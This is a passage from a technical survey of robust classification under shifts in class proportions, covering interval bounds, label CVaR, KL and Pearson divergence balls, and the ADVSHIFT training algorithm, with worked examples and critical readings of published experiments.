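Take the three-class example, with training proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and class risks 0.05, 0.20 and 0.40. Let the bounds be [0.50, 0.80], [0.10, 0.30] and [0.05, 0.20]. The lower bounds use up 0.65 of the probability. The adversary gives the remaining 0.35 to the riskiest classes first: 0.15 takes class 3 to its upper bound, and the last 0.20 takes class 2 to its own. The worst proportions are therefore (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the risk is 0.025 + 0.060 + 0.080 = 0.165. The dual at ν = 0.10 confirms it:

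$$0.10+0.30\times0.10+0.20\times0.30-0.50\times0.05=0.165 .$$

Every ν from 0.05 to 0.20 gives the same value, while ν = 0.30 gives a looser bound of 0.185. The limits on class proportions change the choice between the two classifiers from the first section. The second classifier, with class risks of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25, has a higher training risk than the first (0.135 against 0.115) but a slightly lower worst-case risk of 0.160.

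Some of the six bounds have no effect on the result. The upper bounds on classes 2 and 3 add up to 0.50, so class 1 must make up at least half of the examples, and relaxing its lower bound alone changes nothing. Raising the upper bound on class 3 by 0.01 adds 0.002 to the worst-case risk, because the extra weight has to come from class 2. If the lower bound on class 1 also falls by 0.01, the weight can come from class 1 instead, and the increase is 0.0035. The upper bounds on the risky classes should therefore be set with the most care.

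The dual also shows that limits on class proportions weaken the equal-risk rule, so that only classes strictly between their bounds must have the same risk. At the worst proportions, there is a threshold ν such that classes at their upper bounds have risks of at least ν and classes at their lower bounds have risks of at most ν. In the three-class example, no class is strictly between its bounds, so all three risks can differ.

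For training, the learner minimises the dual over θ and ν together. If the class risks are convex in θ, so is the whole problem, because each class's term is a convex, non-decreasing function of its risk. A class has weight u_k while its risk is above ν and l_k while it is below. The weight therefore depends on the class's average loss, which small batches estimate poorly for rare classes. A batch of 128 has about one example of a class with a proportion of 1%. Because the terms are convex, computing the dual from such noisy estimates overstates it on average.

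Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre work with V directly instead of using batches. They divide every feature into a finite number of levels and count how often each combination of levels occurs in each class. These counts give them the best classifier for any class proportions. Their algorithm starts at the training proportions, finds the best classifier for them, and moves the proportions in the direction of its class risks, so that classes with higher risk gain weight. It then projects the proportions back onto the allowed set and repeats. In the two-class example, the class risks are initially 0.01 and 0.81, so q rises from 0.1 until it reaches 0.30 and stays there.

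The algorithm converges, but the proven rate is slow. With two classes and the recommended step sizes of 1/n, the bound on the remaining gap is still about 0.18 after a million steps, which is loose for a risk that cannot exceed 0.5. The need to count examples for each combination of features is a more serious limitation. Fifteen features with two levels each have 32,768 combinations, so few combinations would have enough examples. *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier* reports using a clustering algorithm for mixed numeric and categorical features.

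Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre tested the method on the Framingham heart study, in which 15% of 3,658 patients developed coronary heart disease over ten years. They centred the bounds on the training proportions and widened them step by step until the set included the least favourable proportions. As the bounds widened, the gap between the two class risks narrowed and the classifier found more of the patients who later fell ill, while the worst-case risk rose towards its unrestricted maximum. Training took about 0.67 seconds, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary classifier and 0.35 for the unrestricted minimax classifier, for which the projection is simpler. The experiment confirms that adjusting the bounds moves the classifier between these two extremes, but it involves only two classes, where a box is an interval. Gilet, Guyomard and colleagues (2024) report in *Softmin Discrete Minimax Classifier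 for Imbalanced Classes and Prior Probability Shifts* that a later criterion scales to the hundred classes of CIFAR-100.

### Upper bounds proportional to the training proportions

With many classes, setting two bounds for each is laborious. Xu, Dan and colleagues reduce the choice to a single number α between 0 and 1. The adversary may multiply the weight of any class by at most 1/α, so that

$$0\le q_k\le \frac{p_k}{\alpha}.$$

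They call the resulting worst-case risk label CVaR. The CVaR of the previous section averages the losses of the worst fraction α of the examples. Label CVaR first replaces each example's loss by the risk of its class, so it cannot single out the errors within a class. Its dual follows from the interval formula with l_k = 0 and u_k = p_k/α:

$$\min_\nu\ \Big\{\nu+\frac1\alpha\sum_k p_k(R_k-\nu)_+\Big\}.$$

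At α = 0.5, the upper bounds in the three-class example are 1.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The adversary puts the maximum weight on class 3 (0.2) and class 2 (0.4), and the remaining 0.4 on class 1. The risk is 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.18, and the dual gives the same value at ν = 0.05. At α = 1, the risk equals the training risk of 0.115. It rises to 0.28 at α = 0.25 and to 0.40 for α ≤ 0.1, where class 3 can take all the weight.

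A single α treats proportional changes in common and rare classes alike. For the bank's complaints to rise from 10% of messages to 40%, α must be at most 0.25. But at α = 0.25, any class with a training proportion above 25% may take over completely. Xu and colleagues therefore also propose heterogeneous label CVaR, which has a separate α_k for each class and the dual

$$\min_\nu\ \Big\{\nu+\sum_k \frac{p_k}{\alpha_k}(R_k-\nu)_+\Big\}.$$

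Because the user can choose each α_k, this form can express any set of upper bounds, but it still has no lower bounds. In the three-class example, the interval bounds gave 0.165 partly because the upper bounds on classes 2 and 3 were tight. If the upper bound on class 2 were loose, only a lower bound could guarantee a minimum share of class 1.

Another simple choice is to give every class the same upper bound, 1/m. The adversary then puts weight 1/m on each of the m riskiest classes, so the worst-case risk is the mean of the m largest class risks. In the example, this is 0.40 for m = 1, 0.30 for m = 2 and 0.217 for m = 3. When m equals the number of classes, only equal proportions satisfy the bounds, so the objective weights every class equally, as in balanced training. Equal upper bounds ignore the training proportions and may exclude them. At m = 2, for example, the proportion of class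 1 cannot exceed 0.5, although it is 0.7 in training. The worst-case risk is then not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the risk under the training distribution.

### Results on Covertype

Xu and colleagues compared four losses on Covertype, a public dataset on forest cover with seven classes. They trained a logistic regression on 11,340 examples and tested it on 565,892. As well as proving generalisation bounds for the two robust losses, they report these test results:

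| Training loss | Average risk | Worst-class risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heterogeneous label CVaR | 0.3979 | 0.4907 |
| Label CVaR | 0.3384 | 0.5037 |
| Standard | 0.3275 | 0.5111 |
| Balanced | 0.3765 | 0.5333 |

Both robust losses slightly reduced the risk of the worst class. Heterogeneous label CVaR lowered it by two percentage points compared with standard training, but raised the average risk by seven. That would be worthwhile only under a severe shift towards the worst class. Balanced training was worse than standard training on both measures. It weights classes equally, which helps rare classes, but the class with the highest risk need not be rare.

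The parameters of the better result deserve a closer look. To avoid setting seven separate values, Xu and colleagues compute them from a scale c, which is at most 1, and a temperature T:

$$\alpha_k=c\,\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

The default is T = 1, which gives α_k = c·p_k, so the upper bound on each class's proportion is p_k/α_k = 1/c. Since c is at most 1, this bound is at least 1, so it has no effect. The risk of 0.4907 therefore came from minimising the largest class risk with no effective limit on the class proportions.

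Xu and colleagues also tried T = 0.8 and T = 1.2, apparently with c = 0.05 throughout, and got worst-class risks of 0.5408 and 0.5050. At that value of c, the upper bounds exceed 1 for all three temperatures, so all three runs had the same objective. Their results still spread over five points, which is more than the advantage over standard training. This spread must come from the optimiser, which takes steps of different sizes for different classes, or from chance.

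The figures for label CVaR are also uncertain. In a second comparison, a run with α = 0.1 had the same worst-class risk of 0.5037 but an average risk of 0.4060 instead of 0.3384. The worst-class risk was 0.4932 at α = 0.05 but rose to 0.5474 at α = 0.01, which is worse than with standard training. A smaller α lets the adversary concentrate on fewer classes, which should lower the worst-class risk on the training data. The increase on test data may reflect overfitting to those classes or poor optimisation. These results from 2020 show that training against the worst class can help a linear model slightly, but not that proportional upper bounds are better than none.

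The evidence on synthetic data is clearer. In a two-class problem with 100,000 training examples, 80% to 98% of them from the common class, both robust losses gave a lower worst-class risk than standard and balanced training, and the choice of α or T made little difference. A single threshold separates the classes and data are plentiful, so the class risks are easy to estimate and optimise.

### Deep networks with few minority examples

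Large neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly. Every training loss is then near zero, so the adversary cannot use the losses to identify the worst class, and class weights have little effect. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (Choi and Seo, 2025) addresses both problems with an algorithm for data with few examples of some classes.

The algorithm sets aside 20% of the training examples of each class. It trains the network on the other 80% for given target proportions q, then uses the held-out examples to measure the error on each class and update q. In the last 30 of 330 rounds, it trains on all the data with q fixed. Like the method of Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre, it searches for the least favourable proportions and trains the best classifier for them. This gives the minimax value only if swapping the order of the minimum and maximum leaves the value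 unchanged.

In place of class weights, Choi and Seo adjust the network's scores. During training they add

$$\tau\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

to the score of each class before computing the cross-entropy, where τ is a positive constant. Suppose a class has a training proportion of 1% and a target proportion of 10%, and τ = 1. The adjustment subtracts 2.3 from its score, so the network has to raise its own score for the class by 2.3 to compensate. In use the adjustment is absent, and the network predicts the class more readily. Choi and Seo prove that with τ = 1, a network that would otherwise learn the exact class probabilities for the training data learns the exact probabilities for the target proportions. With few examples the adjustment is often too weak, so they tune τ.

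The second change is in how the adversary updates the target proportions, q. Earlier minimax methods multiply each proportion by an exponential function of the measured class error, so any mistake in the measurement distorts the proportions. Choi and Seo use the measurements only to find the m classes with the highest errors, then move q a small step, here 1%, towards equal weights of 1/m on those classes. For example, if q starts at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), m = 1 and class 3 has the highest measured error, the first step moves q to (0.693, 0.198, 0.109). The equal weights are the adversary's best choice when no class's proportion may exceed 1/m. With m above 1, the search therefore ends up within this limit, and Choi and Seo's convergence proof assumes that the least favourable proportions satisfy it.

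Ranking classes takes fewer examples than measuring their errors accurately. Choi and Seo calculate, using class errors typical of an ordinary network on imbalanced data, that 16 examples per class are enough to place the true worst class among the top three more than 99% of the time. They remark that 16 examples are easy to obtain, but their hardest tests use fewer. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a class reduced to 1% has 50, of which 10 are held out. One of these tests also sets m = 1, which leaves no room for ranking errors.

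The experiments, each run five times, used ResNet32, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with some classes thinned out. In the "long tail" versions, class sizes decline gradually to a given percentage of the largest. In the "step" versions, half the classes keep all their images and the other half keep only that percentage. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, for the worst class and for an equal mix of all classes. Logit adjustment, an older method, corresponds to the same score adjustment with fixed, equal target proportions.

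| Version | Ordinary: worst | Ordinary: equal mix | Logit adjustment: worst | Logit adjustment: equal mix | Minimax: worst | Minimax: equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tail, 10% | 72.5 | 82.3 | 72.6 | 84.3 | 74.5 | 81.1 |
| Long tail, 1% | 35.6 | 66.1 | 56.0 | 74.3 | 59.8 | 70.8 |
| Step, 10% | 33.2 | 77.5 | 55.9 | 82.7 | 70.2 | 78.9 |
| Step, 1% | 3.2 | 56.8 | 41.7 | 72.2 | 51.5 | 65.9 |

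The minimax method had the best worst-class accuracy of the three in every version, leading logit adjustment by 14.3 points on the 10% step version and 9.8 points on the 1% step version. But it is hard to recommend on the long-tail versions. With a tail of 10%, a method that enlarges the margins of rare classes beat it on both the worst class (76.9%) and the equal mix (86.0%). With a tail of 1%, another form of score adjustment came within a point of the minimax method on the worst class, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs, and was four points better on the equal mix.

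On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement over earlier minimax methods came from the new loss. On the 1% step version, the earlier combination of class weights and the exponential update reached 27.4% accuracy on the worst class. Changing only the update gave 25.0%, changing only the loss gave 43.7%, and changing both gave 51.5%. The new update helped less consistently. On the 1% long-tail version, it raised the class-weight method's worst-class accuracy from 49.7% to 54.4%, but on the 10% step version it made no clear difference with either loss. On CIFAR-100, the new method raised worst-class accuracy in all four versions, from 0.2–18.6% with the earlier combination to only 16–24%. Changing only the update also helped in all four, most of all on the 10% step version, where accuracy rose from 0.2% to 14.2%.

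Accuracy is linear in the class proportions, so the table also gives the size of shift that would justify the minimax method. Suppose a share s of the images in use comes from each classifier's worst class and the rest is an equal mix of all ten classes. On the 1% step version, the accuracy of logit adjustment is 72.2 − 30.5s and that of the minimax method is 65.9 − 14.4s. The minimax method is more accurate when s is above 0.39, which means the worst class makes up more than about 45% of all images. On the 10% step version, the worst class has to make up more than 29% of all images.

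## Divergence balls around the training class proportions

A divergence ball needs only one number, a radius that limits how far the class proportions as a whole may move from those in training, whereas interval bounds need up to two numbers for every class. Within that radius, the adversary may raise the proportion of one class a lot or of several classes a little, whichever increases the risk more.

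### The KL ball and its dual

The KL ball of radius r contains all class proportions q with

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}\le r .$$

Suppose the bank's complaints rise from 10% of messages to 40% and the other kinds of message keep their relative proportions. The divergence is then 0.4 log 4 + 0.6 log(0.6/0.9), or about 0.31, so the bank needs a radius at least that large to cover such an outage.

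To obtain the dual, replace the limit with a price γ per unit of divergence. The adversary then maximises Σ q_kR_k − γ KL(q‖p) over all class proportions. Define

$$Z=\sum_k p_k\,e^{R_k/\gamma},\qquad q^*_k=\frac{p_k\,e^{R_k/\gamma}}{Z}.$$

Taking logarithms in the second definition gives R_k = γ log(q*_k/p_k) + γ log Z. Substituting this into the adversary's objective turns it into

$$\sum_k q_kR_k-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\gamma\log Z-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

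A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The maximum is therefore γ log Z, and the adversary reaches it only by choosing q*. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, state the same result as a lemma. Adding γr, as in the general dual, gives the worst-case risk over the ball:

$$\min_{\gamma>0}\ \Big\{\gamma r+\gamma\log\sum_k p_k\,e^{R_k/\gamma}\Big\}.$$

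The worst proportions are the training proportions tilted exponentially towards the high-risk classes. If one class's risk is γ higher than another's, the tilt multiplies the ratio of their proportions by e, about 2.7. A large γ leaves the proportions almost unchanged, and a small γ puts nearly all the weight on the riskiest class.

In the three-class example, the training proportions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the class risks are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.40. For r = 0.25, the best value of γ is about 0.2. The exponential factors are then 1.28, 2.72 and 7.39, and after rescaling the worst proportions are about (0.41, 0.25, 0.34). Their divergence from the training proportions is 0.25, so they lie on the boundary of the ball. The risk rises from 0.115 to about 0.206. Other values of γ give valid but looser bounds, such as 0.234 at γ = 0.1 and 0.233 at γ = 0.4.

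Once r reaches log(1/p_k) for the riskiest class k, the adversary can put all its weight on that class. This threshold is 2.3 in the example and 6.9 with a thousand equally common classes. Any larger radius gives the unrestricted minimax problem.

The derivation above stands, although Zhang and colleagues dispute in an appendix to their paper that the worst proportions in a KL ball are always an exponential tilt. For three equally common classes with losses of 1, 2 and 4 and a radius of 0.01, they report a numerical solution that is not a tilt. Its expected loss is 2.507, but a tilt within the same ball reaches 2.511, so the solver evidently stopped short of the optimum.

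The learner can minimise the dual over the classifier and γ together, and the problem is convex if the class risks are convex in θ. The exponential has to act on each class's average loss. If it acted on each example's loss before averaging, the objective would again be that of the example-level ball, which favours the ordinary classifier. Using class averages makes the dual hard to optimise with small batches, because the exponential magnifies any error in an estimated class risk.

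### The Pearson ball and the variance of class risks

The Pearson divergence between class proportions is Σ(q_k − p_k)²/p_k. With this divergence, the worst case depends mainly on the mean and the spread of the class risks. For any number ν and any q in a ball of radius δ,

$$\sum_k q_kR_k\ \le\ \nu+\sum_k q_k(R_k-\nu)_+\ \le\ \nu+\sqrt{1+\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_k p_k(R_k-\nu)_+^2}\,.$$

The first step uses the fact that the proportions add up to 1, and discards the classes whose risk is below ν. The second uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the bound Σq_k²/p_k ≤ 1 + δ, which holds inside the ball. Minimising the right-hand side over ν gives exactly the worst-case risk, so this minimisation is the dual.

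Write R̄ for the training risk and V for the variance of the class risks under the training proportions. If the best ν lies below every class risk, nothing is discarded, and the minimum has a closed form:

$$\bar R+\sqrt{\delta V},\qquad q_k=p_k\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{\delta}{V}}\,(R_k-\bar R)\Big).$$

The worst-case risk is then the average risk plus √δ times the standard deviation of the class risks. In the three-class example, the standard deviation is 0.112, so δ = 0.5 gives a worst-case risk of 0.115 + 0.707 × 0.112 = 0.194, at class proportions of (0.41, 0.31, 0.28).

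The formula fails when the weight of a low-risk class turns negative. This happens when

$$\delta>\frac{V}{(\bar R-R_{\min})^2},$$

where R_min is the lowest class risk. In the example the limit is about 2.96. At δ = 5, the formula would give class 1 a proportion of −0.21 and a worst-case risk of 0.365. The true worst case drops class 1 altogether and has a risk of 0.351. At δ = 9, the formula gives 0.45, which is more than the risk of any class. It remains an upper bound, because it describes an adversary with more freedom than the real one, but it no longer describes any possible class proportions.

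Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, use the mean of the class risks plus √δ times their standard deviation as the training loss. Their theorem assumes only that the variance is finite and sets no limit on the radius. The gradient of this loss with respect to a class risk is exactly the weight q_k in the formula, so training pushes up the risk of any class with a negative weight. With ten equally common classes, the weights cannot turn negative for any δ up to 1/9. At δ = 0.8, their choice for the larger network, the weight is negative for any class whose risk lies more than 1.12 standard deviations below the mean, and the easiest of ten classes will often be that far below. At δ = 0.3, their choice for the smaller network, the threshold is 1.83 standard deviations, which the easiest class will pass less often. Using the dual with its positive parts, or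 setting negative weights to zero and solving again, would avoid the problem.

### Balls compared with intervals

For small shifts, the KL divergence is about half the Pearson divergence, so r = 0.25 and δ = 0.5 are roughly comparable. The table also includes the interval bounds from the previous section and the second classifier, whose class risks are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25.

| Ambiguity set | Worst proportions, first classifier | Worst-case risk, first classifier | Worst-case risk, second classifier |
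|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball, r = 0.25 | 0.41, 0.25, 0.34 | 0.206 | 0.177 |
| Pearson ball, δ = 0.5 | 0.41, 0.31, 0.28 | 0.194 | 0.174 |
| Intervals | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.165 | 0.160 |

The second classifier has the lower worst-case risk over all three sets, but the gap is larger for the balls because they include distributions in which class 3's proportion exceeds 0.20. For the Pearson ball, the two classifiers have equal worst-case risk at radius δ = 0.12. Below that radius, the first classifier has the lower worst-case risk because its training risk is lower.

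The two divergences differ most for rare classes. Raising a class from 10% to 40% gives a divergence of 0.31 in KL and 1.0 in Pearson, while raising a class from 0.1% to 10% gives 0.37 in KL but 9.8 in Pearson. This is because KL depends on the logarithm of the factor by which a class grows, and Pearson on the factor itself. KL is therefore better for users who fear that a very rare class may become common, but it gives a needlessly pessimistic classifier to those who consider such a jump implausible.

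Intervals allow the user to treat classes differently. A single radius implies an upper limit for each class, but the user cannot set these limits separately. At r = 0.25, the KL ball lets a class's proportion grow from 0.1 to 0.36, from 0.2 to 0.52 or from 0.7 to 0.97. A hospital that knows one disease is stable and another comes in epidemics cannot specify this with r alone.

With intervals, the adversary responds only to the order of the class risks. If the risk of class 2 were 0.39 instead of 0.20, the worst proportions would still be (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), because class 3 would still have the highest risk. In the KL ball, the same change would raise class 2 from 0.25 to about 0.42 and lower class 3 from 0.34 to about 0.22, because class 2 is larger and its risk is now almost as high. Small errors in the estimated risks therefore change the weights only slightly in a ball, but in an interval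 set they can reverse the order of two classes and make their weights jump.

A class that is absent from training stays absent at any radius, as in the example-level balls of Hu and colleagues, because both divergences are infinite if q_k is positive where p_k is zero. Upper bounds proportional to the training proportions also exclude such a class, since any multiple of zero is zero. Only an interval with its own upper bound can include a new class, say up to 5% of examples. The learner then has to assume a risk for that class, because the training data provide no estimate. For the error rate, the safe assumption is 1, since a classifier never predicts a class it was not trained on. The new class could then add up to five percentage points to the error, and no choice of θ would reduce that contribution.

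Balls and intervals also differ in whether they let a class disappear. An interval with a positive lower bound prevents it. In a Pearson ball, the adversary can drop an easy class completely, as in the example at δ = 5. The KL adversary shrinks easy classes but never removes them as long as γ is positive.

### How ADVSHIFT trains against a KL ball

Given the exact class risks, finding the worst proportions in a KL ball takes only a search over the single number γ, even with a thousand classes. But a neural network is trained on a small batch of examples at a time, and its class risks change at every step. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, ADVSHIFT, therefore keeps a running set of adversarial proportions q and updates it alongside the network.

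Each round starts with an ordinary batch from the training data. The algorithm multiplies each example's gradient by q_k/p_k, where k is the example's class, so that the average weighted gradient equals, in expectation, the gradient of the risk under q. For the worst KL proportions in the three-class example, the weights are about 0.59, 1.25 and 3.4. Weighting avoids drawing examples from q directly, which most data-loading systems for ImageNet make difficult. Any standard optimiser can use the weighted gradient. The algorithm estimates p with a moving average over batches, so it does not need to know p in advance.

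The algorithm then estimates each class's risk for the adversary by adding up the losses of that class's examples in the batch and dividing by the expected number of such examples. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. With a thousand equally common classes and a batch of a thousand images, more than a third of the classes have no image in the batch and get an estimate of zero.

An ordinary gradient method would next move q towards the high-risk classes and project it back into the ball. Zhang and colleagues found that a general-purpose solver took more than a minute per projection with a thousand classes, even at a tolerance of 1%. At that speed, 100,000 training steps would need more than two months for the projections alone. Their penalty on the excess divergence avoids the projection. The adversary maximises

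$$\sum_k q_kR_k-c\,\max\{0,\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-r\}.$$

The penalty is zero inside the ball and c times the excess divergence outside it. It gives the same worst-case proportions as the hard limit if c is at least the optimal dual multiplier γ. In the three-class example, γ is about 0.2. With c = 0.1, the adversary would leave the ball and settle at a divergence of about 1.04 instead of 0.25.

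To update q, the algorithm balances the estimated gain in risk against two costs, the penalty and a charge for moving far from the current q. Both costs are KL divergences, so the solution has a closed form. This is a proximal mirror update, a variant of gradient ascent that measures the length of a step by KL instead of ordinary distance:

$$q_k^{\text{new}}\ \propto\ \big(q_k\,p_k^{\,a}\big)^{1/(1+a)}\,e^{\eta g_k}.$$

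Here g_k is the estimated class risk and η is the adversary's learning rate. If q is inside the ball, a = 0 and each proportion is multiplied by a factor that depends on its class risk. With η = 1, the training proportions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) become (0.65, 0.22, 0.13). If q is outside, Zhang and colleagues use a = 1 in their experiments, so the update first takes the geometric mean of q and p. One step from (0.35, 0.25, 0.40) leads to (0.48, 0.25, 0.27) and reduces the divergence from 0.37 to 0.15.

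The closed form excludes the case in which the new q lies exactly on the edge of the ball. The algorithm also uses the old q to choose between a = 0 and a = 1, which Zhang and colleagues say works well when q rarely crosses the edge. But the worst proportions lie on the edge whenever the radius is a real restriction, so q will tend to hover around it. With a = 1 and constant class risks, repeated updates outside the ball lead to an exponential tilt with γ = 1/(2η), where η is the learning rate. In the three-class example, any η above 2.5 would therefore let q settle outside the ball. Zhang and colleagues tuned η for performance, so the effective radius may have differed from the nominal one.

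Because the estimated risks appear in an exponent, one unlucky batch can distort q badly. The algorithm therefore clips the losses at 2 before the adversary uses them. A cross-entropy of 2 means the model gave the right class a probability of about 14%, so the adversary treats every worse mistake as equally bad. The algorithm also adds a small constant ε to keep q from putting nearly all its weight on one class. Clipping too tightly or too loosely reduced accuracy under shift, though the results were still better than with ordinary training. Without ε, performance fell quickly as the radius grew.

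The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the divergence. Its definition, applied to the ball, gives KL(p‖q), which averages over the training proportions, but the update above follows from KL(q‖p), which an appendix on projection also uses. The paper justifies ε by stating that the divergence becomes infinite at the boundary, where some class has no weight. This is true of KL(p‖q), but KL(q‖p) never exceeds log(1/p_k), where k is the rarest class. There is still reason to use ε, because the slope of KL(q‖p) is unbounded near the boundary and a multiplicative update is slow to increase a weight that is almost zero.

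### What the convergence theorem guarantees

A neural network's risk is not convex in its parameters, so no practical method is guaranteed to find the classifier with the lowest worst-case risk. Zhang and colleagues' theorem guarantees only an approximately stationary point, where small changes to θ would hardly improve the objective.

Let F(θ) be the largest penalised risk over all q. F may have kinks where the worst proportions change, so its gradient may not exist there. The theorem therefore uses a smoothed version of F called the Moreau envelope. Its value at θ is the minimum over w of F(w) + L‖w − θ‖², where L measures the smoothness of the objective. If the envelope's gradient is small, θ is close to a point where F is almost stationary. The theorem bounds the number of steps needed for the expected size of this gradient to fall to ε (here a tolerance). The bound is proportional to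 1/ε⁸, so halving ε multiplies it by 256. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that another method has a better rate of 1/ε⁶.

Four assumptions support the result:

- The network's gradient estimates are correct on average and have bounded variance.
- The adversary's gradient estimates are correct on average, and the expected square of their largest entry is bounded.
- The objective is smooth and cannot change arbitrarily fast, and both the risk and the adversary's penalty term are concave in q.
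- The adversary's proportions stay within some fixed divergence of the training proportions.

The last assumption holds for KL(q‖p) when every class occurs in training, because its maximum is then finite. The third is harder to satisfy because the slope of the penalty jumps at the edge of the ball. Networks with the common ReLU activation also have kinks, since ReLU is zero for negative inputs and linear for positive ones. Clipping keeps the adversary's estimates bounded, but the adversary's updates then use the clipped risks instead of the true ones. The proof also assumes plain gradient steps whose size shrinks as the planned number of steps grows, while the experiments used momentum. The theorem makes it plausible that the algorithm converges, but its guarantee does not cover the networks trained in the experiments.

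### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-100

On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs and repeated each experiment ten times. They compared ADVSHIFT with ordinary training, class-balanced training and AGNOSTIC, an earlier method that minimises the largest class risk. They evaluated each model by its largest validation error over all class proportions within a KL threshold, which they increased from zero, where the result is the ordinary error. A threshold of 3 is severe because it allows every example to come from the 50 hardest of the thousand classes.

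ADVSHIFT reduced the error under severe shifts by about 8 percentage points on the training images, but only by about 2.5 points on the validation images. That is a modest gain given that the worst classes have errors of about 80%. The best training radius was r = 0.1. Smaller radii helped less, and larger ones made training unstable. At r = 0.1, the hardest tenth of the classes can grow from 10% of the images to about 26%, which is a much smaller shift than the severe ones in the evaluation.

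Class-balanced training did worse than ADVSHIFT, as one would expect when class rarity is not the problem. The three classes with the highest errors (cassette player, maillot and water jug) all had the same number of training images. AGNOSTIC either adapted its weights so slowly that it behaved like ordinary training, or needed a learning rate so high that training failed. This suggests that the penalised mirror update contributed to ADVSHIFT's gain. However, AGNOSTIC also had no radius constraint, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences.

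Zhang and colleagues also tried fixed weights. They calculated the worst proportions for the ordinary model at three KL distances and trained new models with those proportions from the start. These models did significantly worse on the easy classes and did not match ADVSHIFT's gain on the hard ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network struggles if it has to fit difficult patterns too early. The approach is also doubtful because the worst proportions for the ordinary classifier are not, in general, the least favourable proportions, for which the minimax classifier is best. A new classifier trained on them can have a different set of hard classes.

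On CIFAR-100, with a smaller ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues report a consistent and sizeable improvement over ordinary training. AGNOSTIC did better here than on ImageNet and eventually matched ADVSHIFT under the most extreme shifts, which AGNOSTIC targets. The network was too small to fit the training data perfectly, so some training losses remained for the adversary to use. The paper plots the effect on ordinary accuracy but gives no number for it, which is unfortunate because the method's main drawback is lower accuracy when there is no shift. Zhang and colleagues also note that the radius used in training did not correspond to the shift a model could withstand, even on the training images.

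### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Two newer studies test related objectives, though neither includes ADVSHIFT. Zhi and colleagues apply the Pearson ball to adversarial training, which uses images slightly altered to cause mistakes. Each class's risk is its average loss on the altered images, and the reference proportions are equal. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, their method raised worst-class accuracy under a strong set of attacks from 18.8% to 32.3%, while average accuracy fell only from 47.0% to 46.6%. The trade-off was much less favourable on unaltered images, where worst-class accuracy rose by one point (65.4% to 66.4%) and average accuracy fell by 3.2 points (83.8% to 80.6%).

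A rival method that targets only the worst class came close, with 30.9% on the worst class under attack and 46.8% on average. CIFAR-10 has a thousand test images per class, so the 1.4-point gap in worst-class accuracy is about one standard error and could be chance. The gap was a more convincing 5.3 points on SVHN, a set of house number photographs. On CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy rose only from 1% to 2%. Zhi and colleagues calculate the variance of the class risks within each batch of 128 images, which leaves about one image per class on CIFAR-100, so most of that variance must be noise.

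They also varied the radius from 0.1 to 2. Average accuracy under attack fell steadily as the radius grew, while worst-class accuracy first rose and then fell. The best value for the ResNet-18 was δ = 0.3, which lets one of the ten classes grow from 10% to about 26%. The best radius for ADVSHIFT on ImageNet allowed almost the same shift for a tenth of the classes. In both experiments, training against a moderate shift gave more protection than training against an extreme one, though two experiments are too few to establish a general rule.

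Cetinkaya and colleagues provide the missing figures on ordinary accuracy, but for a different kind of model. Theirs combines the probabilities of eight language models, and training sets only the eight weights. One of their baselines is Group DRO, which trains against the worst mix of classes without a radius. On SST-5, a set of film reviews in five sentiment classes, they replaced a share of the test data with examples of the hardest class. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 20 random splits. The last column shows their own method, which uses the same exponential tilt but sets γ by a target loss instead of a radius.

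| Share replaced by the hardest class | Ordinary | Group DRO | Target-loss method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.31 | 45.3 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| 0.45 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| 0.65 | 37.3 | 38.9 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 28.3 | 32.5 | 36.3 |

Group DRO lost 2.9 points without a shift and gained 4.2 when every review belonged to the hardest class. Because accuracy is linear in the class proportions, the two ends of the table determine the break-even point, which is a share of about 0.41. The target-loss method lost more without a shift (4.9 points) but overtook ordinary weighting slightly earlier, at about 0.38. The comparison between the two robust methods is not quite even, because Cetinkaya and colleagues set their own target for each dataset, at the highest numerically feasible level, but left the other methods' settings fixed.

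On HuffPost, a collection of news headlines, they chose the weights on articles from 2012 to 2015 and tested them on later years, when topics and wording had changed too. In those years, Group DRO was less accurate than ordinary weighting overall (76.3% against 78.1%) and in the worst year (75.6% against 76.8%).

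## Transport costs and the price of changing a label

A divergence ball around the class proportions does not contain changes in the examples themselves, such as the new wording in later HuffPost headlines. A transport ball does. Its adversary may move an example's features, change its label or do both, and pays for each change. The usual transport cost for classification is

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\|x-x'\|+\kappa\,\mathbf 1[y\neq y'],$$

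where the first term is the distance between the features, and the second is κ if the labels differ and 0 otherwise. If the label-change cost κ is 1, changing a label costs as much as moving the features by one unit.

Each of the n training examples has probability 1/n, which the adversary may split among several points. The transport distance from the training data to a distribution q is the lowest average cost of turning the training data into q. The transport ball of radius ε, which many papers call a Wasserstein ball, contains every q within distance ε of the training data.

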